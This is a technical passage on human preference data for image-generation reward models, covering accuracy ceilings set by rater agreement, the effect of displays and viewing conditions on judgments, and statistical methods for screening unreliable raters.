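A predictor given the vote share p for every pair would do best by always choosing the more popular image. It would then match a single vote with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), a study of how similar two images look to people, gives this best case alongside the human score of p² + (1 − p)². The average of m over all pairs is the accuracy ceiling.

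In most datasets only the average agreement A is available, but that is enough to limit the ceiling from both sides. For a single pair, a = m² + (1 − m)², and solving for m gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This curve starts at m = 50% when a = 50%, ends at 100% when a = 100%, and bends downward in between. A curve of this shape has two useful properties. It lies on or above the straight line between its ends, which is the line m = a, so the average of m can't be lower than A. And averaging over unequal pairs gives at most the value of the curve at the average. The ceiling C therefore satisfies

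A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

With A = 0.68, the position within this range depends on how the difficulty is distributed:

- If all pairs are equally hard, the ceiling is (1 + √0.36) / 2 = 80%.
- If half the pairs are coin tosses, the rest must have agreement of 86% to give the same average. A perfect predictor gets 92% of those right and 50% of the coin tosses, so the ceiling is about 71%.
- If every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss, 36% are unanimous and 64% are coin tosses. The ceiling is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%.

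The same calculation gives these ranges for the datasets:

| Votes | Average agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, whole test split | 78.1% | 78% to 87% |
| HPDv2, four strongest generators | 65% | 65% to 77% |
| ImageRewardDB, researchers | 71.2% | 71% to 83% |
| ImageRewardDB, annotators | 65.3% | 65% to 78% |

The share of single votes that went against the majority is one minus the accuracy ceiling. If HPDv2's training labels resemble the test votes on the same four generators, between 23% and 35% of those labels mark the less popular image as preferred, even if no rater made a mistake.

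Repeated votes can narrow the range. Wu and colleagues found that a single annotator matched the averaged ranking of HPDv2's annotators 85.0% of the time. This directly estimates the ceiling, though the estimate is slightly too high if the average included that annotator's own ranking. HPSv2 scored 83.3%, and Ma and colleagues report 85.4% for HPSv3. If both models were tested on single votes, they have almost no room to improve on this test set.

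Estimates from only a few votes can be badly inflated. The 2018 study collected five votes per test item and found people 73.9% consistent on average, while *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) puts the best possible score on the same data at about 80%. If the 73.9% was calculated from the observed vote shares, a fifth of the comparisons match a vote with itself, and agreement between different people is only about 67%. The best possible score can be inflated in a similar way. If people chose at random, the majority choice would still match 69% of the five votes on average, so a predictor that sees those votes would seem to do much better than chance. To avoid this, the majority has to come from different raters than the votes used for the test.

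### PickScore against human raters

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it scored 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, while people scored 68.0%. The test set has 500 pairs of images, each from a different user, and the correct answer is that user's own choice. The people tested hadn't written the prompts and didn't know what the users had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that PickScore outdoes a person without that knowledge.

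The treatment of ties also favors the model. A prediction earns one point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only one of them is a tie. A model declares a tie when the gap between its scores is below a threshold, which the team tuned for each model on a separate validation set. Human raters could also declare ties, but their judgments were not tuned this way.

Because of this rule, the random baseline scored 56.8% instead of 50%. A predictor that always answered "tie" would get this score if 68 of the 500 users had declared ties. When a predictor has no information about a pair, naming an image would then earn 0.50 points on average, and declaring a tie would earn 0.568. The tuned models could benefit from this difference, whereas a person who guessed honestly on hard pairs lost points.

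The 2.5-point difference is 12 or 13 pairs out of 500. With a test set of this size, a score near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. The ±0.142 beside PickScore's result covers only the variation between three training runs, not chance variation in which 500 pairs were in the test.

If the difference is real, though, and 68.0% is a fair estimate of how often two users agree, the ceiling would lie between 68% and 80%, and a score of 70.5% would be possible in most of that range. A person who votes by their own taste scores p² + (1 − p)² on average, while a predictor that has learned the majority taste scores up to m. PickScore learned from more than 4,000 users, so it has a good chance of beating one person's vote without detecting anything in the images that people miss. A fairer comparison would be with the majority vote of several people asked to guess the user's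 choice.

On HPDv2, the measured ceiling of 85.0% is about three quarters of the way up its possible range. If Pick-a-Pic's pairs varied similarly in difficulty, its ceiling would be around 77%, well above PickScore's result. This estimate is rough because 68.0% measures how well outsiders predict the choices of a prompt's author, rather than how often two people from the same group agree. The evidence suggests that PickScore predicts users' choices about as well as a single outsider, and perhaps slightly better.

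### What a gain of one or two points can show

When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 20% of pairs, a two-point gain in accuracy needs about 1,900 independent pairs to exceed the 95% margin of error, and a one-point gain needs about 7,700. Pairs that share a prompt are not fully independent, so ImageReward's test set of 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts gives a less precise estimate than 6,399 independent pairs would.

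Ma and colleagues tested whether predicting a spread for each score makes HPSv3 more accurate. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, a gain they describe as significant, but by only 0.7 on ImageRewardDB, 0.6 on HPDv3 and 0.1 on HPDv2. If they used the standard 500 test pairs for Pick-a-Pic, the gain there amounts to 11 more pairs predicted correctly.

A gain in accuracy on a large enough test set shows that a model better predicts those raters' choices on those kinds of images. How impressive the gain is depends on the ceiling. For a model at 70%, a one-point gain would close the whole remaining gap if the ceiling were 71%, but only a tenth of it if the ceiling were 80%.

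Better accuracy on one dataset may also not carry over to others. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports nearly equal accuracy for HPSv3 (76.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.6%) on HPDv3, but on MMRB2 HPSv3 drops to 60.2% while Gemini stays at 75.1%. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that its reward model scores 74.12% on GenAI-Bench and 84.45% on GenAI-Bench-Verified, beating the previous best reward model by 0.72 and 0.25 points respectively. Those leads are much smaller than the ten-point difference between the two test sets.

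Even on the same benchmark, the scoring procedure can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model does. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* reports 79.9% for GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench when the model scores each of two answers separately, while the benchmark's own paper reports 65.4%.

Average accuracy also says little about how well a predictor compares similar images from one generator, and those comparisons matter most during tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, studied a common form of reinforcement learning in which the generator makes a group of images for one prompt. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 therefore produce the same training signal as four with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reward models often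 give similar images nearly equal scores, so small errors in those scores can determine the direction of training. In their experiments, tuning with HPSv2 oversaturated the pictures, and tuning with another reward model, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising.

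## How displays and viewing conditions affect judgments

Two images from the same generator often differ only in small details, such as a patch of texture, the gap between two fingers or lettering a few pixels high. Whether a rater notices these details depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the light in the room, so even a rater who pays full attention can mislabel a pair.

### What a laboratory fixes, and why

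BT.500, the ITU's rulebook for television tests, bases viewing distance on pixel size. At the "design viewing distance", neighbouring pixels are 1 arcminute apart as seen by the viewer. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the finest detail a person with normal eyesight can resolve. For a 1920 × 1080 picture, the design viewing distance is 3.2 times the picture's height. Viewers who sit much further away miss some of the picture's detail, and those who sit much closer start to see individual pixels.

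Laboratory tests take place in low room light, on a screen with a peak brightness of 70 to 250 candelas per square metre. For tests under home conditions, the ITU sets the light falling on the screen at 200 lux and allows a peak of up to 500 candelas. In both cases, an inactive screen should be no more than 2% as bright as the peak. Room light matters because the screen reflects some of it. At 200 lux, a matte screen that scatters back 4% of the light adds about 2.5 candelas to every part of the picture, or 1.3% of a 200-candela peak. At 2,000 lux, beside a sunny window, it adds about 25 candelas, and shadows lose most of their contrast.

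The ITU says that rescaling must not add visible artefacts and that testers who use consumer screens must switch off all image processing. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine texture along with any flaws in it. The ITU also asks that reports give each display's size, make and model, because there is some evidence that display size affects the results.

The ITU has a separate recommendation for multimedia, P.910, and its members approved the latest edition in July 2026. That edition, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (ITU, 2026), lists comparing how one device performs in several environments as one use of its methods. The previous edition (ITU, 2023) already covered both controlled and uncontrolled environments. The 2021 edition, as cited in Naderi and Cutler's *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022),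 sets an eyesight standard of normal colour vision and no mistakes on the 20/30 line of an eye chart. Someone who can just read that line resolves details of 1.5 arcminutes.

### The same image on a phone and on a monitor

The number of image pixels that fit into one degree of the viewer's visual field is

pixels per degree = 0.01745 × viewing distance / width of one image pixel.

At 60 pixels per degree, each pixel covers exactly 1 arcminute. An image 1,024 pixels wide, shown unscaled on a 24-inch 1920 × 1080 monitor, has pixels 0.277 mm wide, which gives 38 pixels per degree from 60 cm away. A phone that fits the same image into a width of 70 mm makes each image pixel 0.068 mm wide. Another ITU recommendation puts normal reading distance at about 35 cm, which gives 89 pixels per degree. If the phone shows two images side by side, each is half as wide and the figure doubles to 179.

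The table gives the apparent size of three details in arcminutes:

| Detail in the image | Monitor | Phone, full width | Phone, side by side | Needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of lines one pixel wide | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 1 |
| Gap of 3 pixels between two fingers | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | about 1 |
| Letter 10 pixels high | 16 | 6.7 | 3.4 | about 5 |

The person at the monitor can see the fine texture, the gap between the fingers and the letters. The phone user viewing one image at full width misses the texture but can count the fingers and just about read the letters. When the phone shows two images side by side, the letters are too small to read and the gap between the fingers is at the limit of visibility. These thresholds apply to sharp black-and-white detail, so a faint line between two fingers of the same colour must be wider to be seen.

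Phone users can bring the screen closer, but at 25 cm, which the ITU considers the closest comfortable distance, a single pixel of the full-width image still covers slightly less than 1 arcminute. Zooming in helps more, if the rater takes the time and the application allows it. Two of these images side by side need 2,048 pixels, but the monitor is only 1,920 pixels wide, so the browser has to shrink or stack them.

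### How crowd tests check the conditions

Naderi and Cutler built an open-source version of P.910 for raters working at home. Their software detects each rater's device type, screen resolution and refresh rate, and turns away raters whose equipment falls below the researchers' minimum. It downloads each video completely before playing it, so that a slow connection can't affect playback.

The standard colour-vision test has 15 plates and takes too long for a short online task. The researchers gave the full test to 300 crowd workers and 191 people from online communities about colour blindness, and found that two of the plates were enough to identify colour-blind people with 98% accuracy. Six percent of the crowd workers were colour-blind.

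The test for sharpness of vision starts by measuring the size of a pixel on the rater's screen. To do this, the rater adjusts a picture of a credit card until it reaches the specified size. The software then draws broken rings at a size that requires 20/30 vision from 50 cm, and the rater has to find the gap in three out of five. The gap is 0.22 mm wide, less than one pixel on the 24-inch monitor above, so a coarse screen can make the test harder for someone with good eyes.

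To check screen brightness and room light, raters count the shapes in a grid of 16 grey squares, some of which contain a circle or a triangle. The shapes differ from their background by only four steps out of 256, so they disappear if the screen is badly adjusted or the room is too bright. Raters who miscount adjust the screen or the lighting and try again. All raters then count the shapes in another grid without being told whether they were right, and the researchers later discard the work of anyone who miscounted this time.

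Viewing distance is harder to check, because an ordinary web page can't measure it. Naderi and Cutler instead ask raters to compare three pairs of images. One image in each pair is blurred, and raters say which looks better or that they see no difference. A blur a few pixels wide covers a smaller angle from further away, so each strength of blur disappears at a different distance. The researchers chose the three strengths in an experiment with a small group at known distances:

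- Most people notice the weakest blur only if they sit too close.
- People at the intended distance notice the medium blur.
- People notice the strongest blur even from too far away.

A rater who misses the medium blur but notices the strongest one is probably sitting too far from the screen, so the software asks them to move closer. Poor eyesight would produce the same answers, which is a good reason to test eyesight first.

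The intended viewing distance is 1.5 times the height of the screen, or about 45 cm for a 24-inch monitor. Under the instructions for the eyesight test, raters must stay between 50 and 75 cm away throughout. Raters with screens smaller than about 27 inches cannot meet both conditions, and most raters had screens between 11 and 24 inches.

### How closely crowd ratings match the laboratory

Naderi and Cutler tested the system on two sets of high-definition video clips, each of which 24 people had already graded in a laboratory. In six crowd studies, the correlation between the average crowd grades and the laboratory averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Five of these studies used the same clips with new raters each time, and their results correlated with one another at 0.97 on average.

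They also compared raters who passed a check with those who failed it:

| Check | Correlation with laboratory, passed | Correlation with laboratory, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing distance | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Brightness and room light | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Sharpness of vision | 0.91 | 0.87 |

These differences probably overstate the effect of the conditions, because careless people are more likely to miscount shapes or misjudge a blur, and their grades would be worse on any screen. The eyesight comparison is less affected by this problem because it includes only raters who passed all the other checks, and it shows the smallest difference. Even so, 13.3% of the submissions that passed every other check came from people who failed the eyesight test.

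In a separate experiment, Naderi and Cutler left out the screen calibration and the brightness check. The correlation with the laboratory's grades fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and the share of clips with significantly different grades rose from 16% to 23%. With all the checks in place, half of the clips that still differed came from the two conditions with video compressed to 1.0 and 1.2 megabits per second. Naderi and Cutler suspect that screen size caused these differences, because the laboratory had used a 40-inch display.

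A correlation of 0.95 is also compatible with many errors on close comparisons. The clips ranged from very poor to excellent, and nearly any method can distinguish those extremes. After correcting for differences in how the two groups used the scale, the crowd averages typically differed from the laboratory averages by 0.3 to 0.5 of a grade. With independent errors of 0.3, two clips that are 0.4 grades apart in the laboratory would be ranked in the opposite order by the crowd about one time in six.

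Standards bodies have not settled whether crowd tests can replace laboratory tests. The ITU published a technical report, *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), but later stopped work on a full recommendation for video, *Subjective evaluation of video and audiovisual quality with the crowdsourcing approach*. According to SIGMM Records, a newsletter for multimedia researchers, the Video Quality Experts Group was still discussing the question at a recent meeting.

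### Evidence that conditions matter little

For *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (2015), Ghadiyaram and Bovik collected more than 350,000 ratings of 1,162 photographs from over 8,100 people. Most photographs came from phone cameras and had natural flaws such as blur, grain and bad exposure. The raters used whatever screens they had and graded each picture on a 100-point slider. They reported their device and their distance from the screen in a survey at the end.

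Desktop users who sat less than 15 inches from the screen gave about the same average ratings as those who sat 15 to 30 inches away, and device type also had little effect on ratings. For five control images that another study had already rated, the crowd's average ratings ranked the images in nearly the same order as the earlier scores but differed from them by 4.65 points on average.

Ghadiyaram and Bovik's results are good evidence that average ratings of visibly flawed photographs remain stable under ordinary variation in viewing conditions. They are weaker evidence that the conditions have no effect, since the comparisons of distance and device used only five images and relied on self-reported information from raters. Ghadiyaram and Bovik do not rule out an effect of viewing distance, and they suggest that more detailed information about the displays might reveal an effect of the device.

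The comparisons could also have missed a fairly large effect. Individual ratings of the same image had a standard deviation of about 19 points. With 40 raters at each distance, a difference between two averages would have to exceed 8 points to be statistically significant.

### Why averages can hide an effect on single votes

Even a shift of 8 points on a 100-point scale can change many votes between similar images. If one person's ratings of two images vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 19 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 19 × √2, or about 27 points. Suppose viewing on a phone hides a flaw in one image and raises its rating by 8 points relative to the other. If the two images were rated equally on a monitor, the flawed image's vote share rises from 50% to 62%. If the flawed image was rated 50 points lower on a monitor, its vote share rises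 only from 3% to 6%.

The effect on close pairs is probably larger than this. Someone who grades harshly usually grades both images harshly, so choosing between two images is less noisy than comparing two separate ratings. With less noise, the same 8 points would change more votes.

Devices can also affect preferences in opposite directions that cancel out in an average. Suppose that 70% of phone users prefer image A for its lighting, while 70% of monitor users prefer image B because its hands look right. With equal numbers of both, each image gets half the votes, but two people on the same kind of device agree 58% of the time, and two people on different kinds agree only 42% of the time. In a dataset with one vote per pair, the recorded preference depends partly on which device the rater used.

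### What this means for the preference datasets

None of the four main datasets records how raters viewed the images, so how much viewing conditions affected the judgments in each dataset is unknown unless raters have judged its pairs again under known conditions.

The display's effect on judgments probably differs between datasets. ImageRewardDB's annotators compared up to nine images at a time, and each image must have been small if they were all on screen together. On a phone, each image in Midjourney's two-by-two grid would be as small as those in the side-by-side example above. HPDv3's own annotators were instructed to consider fine detail, which not every screen shows equally well.

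If raters can't see malformed fingers, their votes won't train the generator to avoid them. Diffusion-DPO would reinforce any flaws in the winning image that the rater couldn't see. Training on votes cast on small screens may therefore improve composition and lighting more than hands and lettering.

Venkataramanan and Bovik (2024) argue in *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* that uncontrolled viewing is more realistic for streamed video, because people watch at home under widely varying conditions, though their own crowd study excluded phones and tablets. By the same reasoning, votes cast on phones may be the right target for a generator whose pictures people mostly view on phones, but they are a poor target for posters or book illustrations. Without a record of the voters' devices, a developer can't tell which use a dataset suits.

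### An experiment to measure the effect

Researchers could take several hundred pairs from these datasets, including many close ones, and note whether the images in each pair differ mainly in texture, hands, lettering or composition. Raters would judge the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart. A control group would use a calibrated monitor both times. A second group would use the monitor once and a phone once, in random order. People sometimes change their minds even on the same screen, so the effect of the phone would be the share of choices that reverse in the second group minus the share in the control group.

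If people reversed 15% of their choices when judging again on the same screen and 20% when judging again on a different one, about 900 repeated judgments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher, because judgments by the same person are not independent. Random assignment to groups also matters, because comparing people who prefer phones with people who prefer monitors would mix up the effect of the screen with differences in age or taste.

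A third group could use the monitor both times, but in one session see the images shrunk to the size they appear on a phone. This would separate the effect of size from the effects of the phone's colours and brightness. The researchers could then train one reward model on the phone votes and another on the monitor votes for the same pairs, and compare how the two models score images with malformed hands or garbled text.

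## Screening unreliable raters

After a test, image-quality laboratories remove raters whose grades don't fit with everyone else's, or give those grades less weight. Both approaches need several grades for each image, so preference pairs with a single vote need other checks.

### The BT.500 rejection rule

The best-known procedure comes from the ITU's BT.500. In the invented example below, eight raters (A to H) grade five images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

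| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.63 | 1.30 | 3.1 | 1.02 to 6.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.38 | 1.30 | 3.1 | −0.23 to 4.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.50 | 1.07 | 4.9 | −1.28 to 8.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.63 | 1.30 | 3.1 | 1.02 to 6.23 |
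| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 0.89 to 4.86 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each image, calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis of the grades. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared value. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few grades lie far from the rest.
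2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, set limits 2 standard deviations above and below the mean. Otherwise, set them √20 (about 4.47) standard deviations away. No distribution has more than 5% of its values further out than that.
3. For each rater, count the grades at or above the upper limit (P) and the grades at or below the lower limit (Q).
4. Reject the rater if (P + Q) / (number of grades) is more than 5% and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is less than 30%.

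Rater H's grade is below the lower limit on image 1 and above the upper limit on image 2, so P and Q are both 1. The ratios are 2/5 = 40% and 0/2 = 0%, so H is rejected. Rater G's grade is below the lower limit on image 4 and never above an upper limit. G's ratios are 20% and 100%, so G stays. The 30% condition keeps raters who are merely harsh or generous, since their grades outside the limits all fall on one side.

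H's grade of 1 for image 3 is not counted, although six of the other seven raters gave that image exactly 4. Their close agreement raises the kurtosis above 4, which widens the limits to 4.47 standard deviations from the mean. In a panel of N raters, no grade can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean, or 4.25 for a panel of 20. The ITU recommends the rule only for small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20, and in a panel of that size no grade can fall outside the wider limits.

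Viola and Janowski (2025), in *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, tested the rule on simulated laboratory tests with 24 raters and 160 items, shuffling some raters' grades at random. When the other raters were very precise, the rule detected a single shuffled rater about 90% of the time. It detected none once 17 or more were shuffled. When ten raters were shuffled and the rest were typical, the average grades were wrong by 0.52 without screening and by up to 0.27 with it.

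Viola and Janowski had better results with a correlation rule from P.910, the ITU's recommendation for multimedia, than with the kurtosis rule. The correlation rule removes the rater whose grades correlate least with the panel's mean grades if the correlation is below 0.75, then recalculates the means and repeats. It removed every rater whose grades had been fully shuffled and almost nobody else. Viola and Janowski advise against the kurtosis rule, but it is still in the 2023 edition of BT.500, next to a correlation rule with different thresholds.

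### Estimating bias and inconsistency

Rejection discards everything a person said, including the useful part. The alternative is to estimate what is wrong with each rater's grades and correct for it. The usual model for the grade that rater i gives image j is

u_ij = q_j + b_i + v_i ε_ij,

where q_j is the image's true quality, b_i is the rater's bias (how generous or harsh they are), v_i is their inconsistency and ε_ij is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed grades most probable. For normally distributed noise, this means minimizing the sum over all grades of

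log v_i + (u_ij − q_j − b_i)² / (2 v_i²).

BT.500 gives a simple way to weight raters by their consistency. It starts with the ordinary mean for each image and takes each rater's bias as their average difference from those means. It then subtracts the image's mean and the rater's bias from every grade, and the spread of what remains is the rater's inconsistency, v_i. Each image gets a new average of the bias-corrected grades, with each rater weighted by 1/v_i². The calculation repeats until the averages stop changing.

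In the example, the first round gives G a bias of −1.4 and an inconsistency of 0.79, so G's grade of 3 for image 1 counts as 4.4. H has a bias of −0.6 and an inconsistency of 1.93. H's share of the total weight falls from 12.5% in a plain average to 1%, and G's falls to 6%. G's grades still have some effect on the result, but H's have almost none.

Rater C, whose grades are closest to the means, has 37% of the weight after one round and more than half after two. In the extreme case, the estimated qualities match one rater's bias-corrected grades exactly, and that rater's inconsistency can shrink to zero. The term log v_i then falls without limit, so the mathematically best fit ignores every other rater. The risk is greatest when each rater has graded only a few images.

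The 2023 edition of BT.500 recommends this method for "challenging test conditions" and gives crowdsourcing as an example. Its printed formula for inconsistency uses the raw grade, but it should use what is left of the grade after subtracting the mean and the bias, as Viola and Janowski do. Anyone who followed the printed version would treat generous raters as inconsistent. The ITU's 2023 edition of P.910, since replaced, included both the weighting method and screening by correlation.

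### A stress test of outlier detection

*Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) looks for the ratings that do the most damage to each screening method. Saupe simulated 250 tests, each with 20 images and 30 honest raters, and then added five attackers to each test. The simulations used image qualities and rater characteristics estimated from a large set of real photo ratings.

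A genetic algorithm chose the attackers' grades. It started with random sets of grades, kept those that distorted the final scores most, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for 300 generations. The error below is the typical distance between the recovered and the true quality on a five-grade scale. Plain averages had an error of 0.115 before the attack. The last column gives the attackers' share of the final weight, which would be 14% if every rater counted equally.

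| Method | Error after attack | Attackers' share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy search (removes the five raters whose absence leaves the most agreement) | 0.21 | 5% |
| Mean absolute z-score | 0.21 | 8% |
| Negative log-likelihood (removes raters with improbable grades) | 0.22 | 8% |
| ESQR (gives surprising grades less weight) | 0.29 | 12% |
| ZREC (weights raters by their z-scores) | 0.35 | 27% |
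| SUREAL (the bias-and-inconsistency model) | 0.35 | 25% |
| No screening | 0.37 | 14% |
| BT.500 kurtosis rule | 0.37 | 15% |
| BT.500 correlation rule | 0.43 | 18% |
| P.910 correlation rule | 1.58 | 77% |

None of the ITU's three rejection rules did better than leaving the attackers in. The kurtosis rule caught no attackers. The entropy search had an unfair advantage because Saupe supplied the number of attackers. The z-score method didn't use that number and is very simple. It expresses each grade as a number of standard deviations from the image's mean, ignores the sign, and removes any rater whose average exceeds 1.

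When Saupe let raters use a continuous scale, the bias-and-inconsistency model's weakness became much worse. In 245 of the 250 tests, the model gave all the weight to one attacker and none to the 30 honest raters.

Viola and Janowski found the P.910 rule the best of the rejection rules, but in Saupe's tests it removed 93% of the honest raters. The range of image quality probably explains most of the difference. Viola and Janowski estimate a typical inconsistency of about 0.65 grades. If the images' true qualities have a standard deviation of 1.2 grades, a rater that inconsistent will correlate with them at 0.88, well above the rule's threshold of 0.75. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the correlation is 0.61 and the rule removes a good rater. Saupe notes that the threshold was meant for video tests and that a lower one might work better. Images from a single modern generator tend to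 be close in quality, so the rule would remove good raters there too.

Saupe also shows that it is misleading to compare methods by how much their results change when bad ratings are added, as earlier studies did. By that measure, the P.910 rule was the most robust of seven methods against random clickers, yet its results were the furthest from the truth. It had thrown out so many raters that adding a few bad ones made little difference.

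The attack is much harsher than anything a distracted crowd worker would do, because the algorithm had access to the true qualities. It is good evidence about worst cases but only weak evidence about the effects of ordinary carelessness.

### Why single choices need other methods

Wang and Yuan (2024), in *Perceptual Constancy Constrained Single Opinion Score Calibration for Image Quality Assessment*, note that the standard screening methods don't work for an image with only one opinion, because they compare raters. Their method compares images, using a neural network to estimate the difference in quality between two images and adjusting each image's score to fit the scores of others. On one set of photographs, this raised the correlation between single grades and the average of many grades from 0.69 to 0.76. The gain is useful, but the method can't show whether a particular rater was paying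 attention.

More votes would not make the BT.500 rule suitable for pairs. A choice between two images has no size, so votes for the less popular image can't differ in how far off they are. If a large panel's votes are coded as 0 and 1, the rule counts minority votes as outliers when they make up 17% to 20% of the total, or less than 5%. It does not count them at 10%, because the kurtosis is then too high for the narrower limits to apply.

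The bias term has little meaning for pairs either, because grading both images half a point too low doesn't change which one a rater chooses. Other biases do matter, such as a habit of clicking on the left.

### Checks that work for pairs

**Known-answer pairs** have one image that is clearly worse, such as a badly damaged copy of the other. Naderi and Cutler's crowd version of P.910 gives raters two test clips for every ten real ones. One is known to be excellent or bad, and the other shows a message telling the rater which grade to give. These tests, together with checks on playback time, screen brightness and grades that hardly varied, removed 29% of submissions in five of their studies and 21% in the sixth. Guessing is a bigger problem with pairs than with grades, because a rater who clicks at random passes a single known-answer pair half the time. The chance of passing five in a row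 is only 3%.

**Repeated pairs** measure how consistently a rater chooses. BT.500 suggests repeating some items between sessions. On pairs with a clear difference, a careful rater almost always chooses the same image again, and a rater who is guessing does so half the time. Someone who guesses on 30% of these pairs repeats about 75% of their choices. Close pairs are less useful because careful raters also change their minds about them.

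Swapping left and right when a pair is shown again catches people who favour one side. A person who always clicks on the left gives the same answer every time if the order stays the same, but contradicts themselves on every swapped pair. Counting left and right clicks is a simpler check, provided the sides are random. In Pick-a-Pic, the winning image stays for the next round, so if it also stays in place, a careful user may have good reason to click on the same side many times in a row.

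Response times are best for catching extremes. A vote cast in under a second is suspicious, but a slow vote may only mean that the rater was interrupted. The pattern over many pairs is more informative than any single response time. People usually take longer over close decisions, so a rater who is equally fast on easy and hard pairs may not be looking at the images.

### Modelling each rater's reliability

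If several people judge the same pairs, a statistical model can estimate the raters' reliability and the right answers together. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979, for doctors assessing patients. For pairs, it gives each rater two probabilities, one of answering "left" when the left image is better and one of answering "right" when the right image is. The fitting alternates between two steps:

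1. Using the current probabilities for each rater, calculate how likely each image is to be the better one.
2. Using those likelihoods as provisional answers, recalculate how often each rater is right.

Suppose one rater is correct 90% of the time and chooses the left-hand image, while two others are correct 60% of the time and choose the right-hand image. If both images were equally likely to be better before the votes, the odds in favour of the left-hand image are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the more reliable rater outweighs the other two.

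The Dawid-Skene model treats every pair as equally difficult. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, combines rater reliability with the Bradley-Terry model, so it expects more disagreement on close pairs. For rater k,

P(k prefers A to B) = η_k sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) sigmoid(r_B − r_A).

A rater's reliability η_k is 1 if they follow the shared scores, 0.5 if they guess, and 0 if they consistently vote against the scores. When image A scores 2 points more than image B, a rater with η = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with η = 0.9 chooses it 80% of the time, and a guesser chooses it 50% of the time. A wrong vote on a close pair therefore hardly lowers η, but repeated wrong votes on clear pairs lower it a lot.

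Crowd-BT can work with one vote per pair, as long as different raters' comparisons have images in common. Most of the public training data lack this overlap, because usually only one person judged each image. The newly annotated part of HPDv3 has plenty of overlap, but only its makers know who cast which vote, so nobody else could fit such a model.

### HPDv3's entry test

Screening can also happen before anyone starts work. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs, and report 80% "convergence" among them. The 20 pairs in each candidate's test came at random from this set, and the pass mark was 16 matches. If a candidate matches each label with probability s, the chance of passing is

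P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) s^k (1 − s)^(20 − k), for k from 16 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20.

| Chance of matching each label | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The test is very good at screening out guessers, but it also rejects more than a third of people who agree with the artists 80% of the time. If the 80% convergence means that each artist chose the labelled image on about 80% of pairs, a typical artist on the reference panel would fail the test 37% of the time.

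The test also changes whose taste the dataset records. Suppose all applicants are equally careful but their tastes differ, so that 70% of them agree with the artists on 80% of pairs and the other 30% agree on only 70%. The test would cut the second group's share from 30% to 14%. Ma and colleagues say they set no fixed standard for judging the main pairs because preference is subjective, but the entry test has already narrowed the range of preferences by then.

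Testing raters only on pairs with an obvious answer would reduce this effect. If careful raters match 95% of the labels whatever their taste, 99.7% of them pass, and a guesser still has a 0.6% chance of passing.

### Telling carelessness from dissent

Every method that compares raters with the majority can mistake unusual raters for unreliable ones. Someone who cares more about style than about the prompt may agree with the majority on only half of the disputed pairs, about as often as someone choosing at random. The z-score method that did well in Saupe's test would remove both G and H from the table of grades above, although G may only be a harsh grader.

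Crowd-BT's formula has this problem. If every image score changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. The votes alone therefore can't show whether the majority is reliable and the minority usually wrong, or the other way round. Fitting the model requires assuming that most people are reliable, which results in a low η for anyone with the opposite taste.

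Checks that compare people with themselves don't depend on the majority:

| Rater | Matches the majority | Passes obvious known-answer pairs | Repeats choices, same order | Repeats choices, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always clicks on the left | Half the time | Half the time | Always | Never |
| Careful, with common taste | Usually | Nearly always | Usually | Usually |
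| Careful, with unusual taste | Less often | Nearly always | Usually | Usually |

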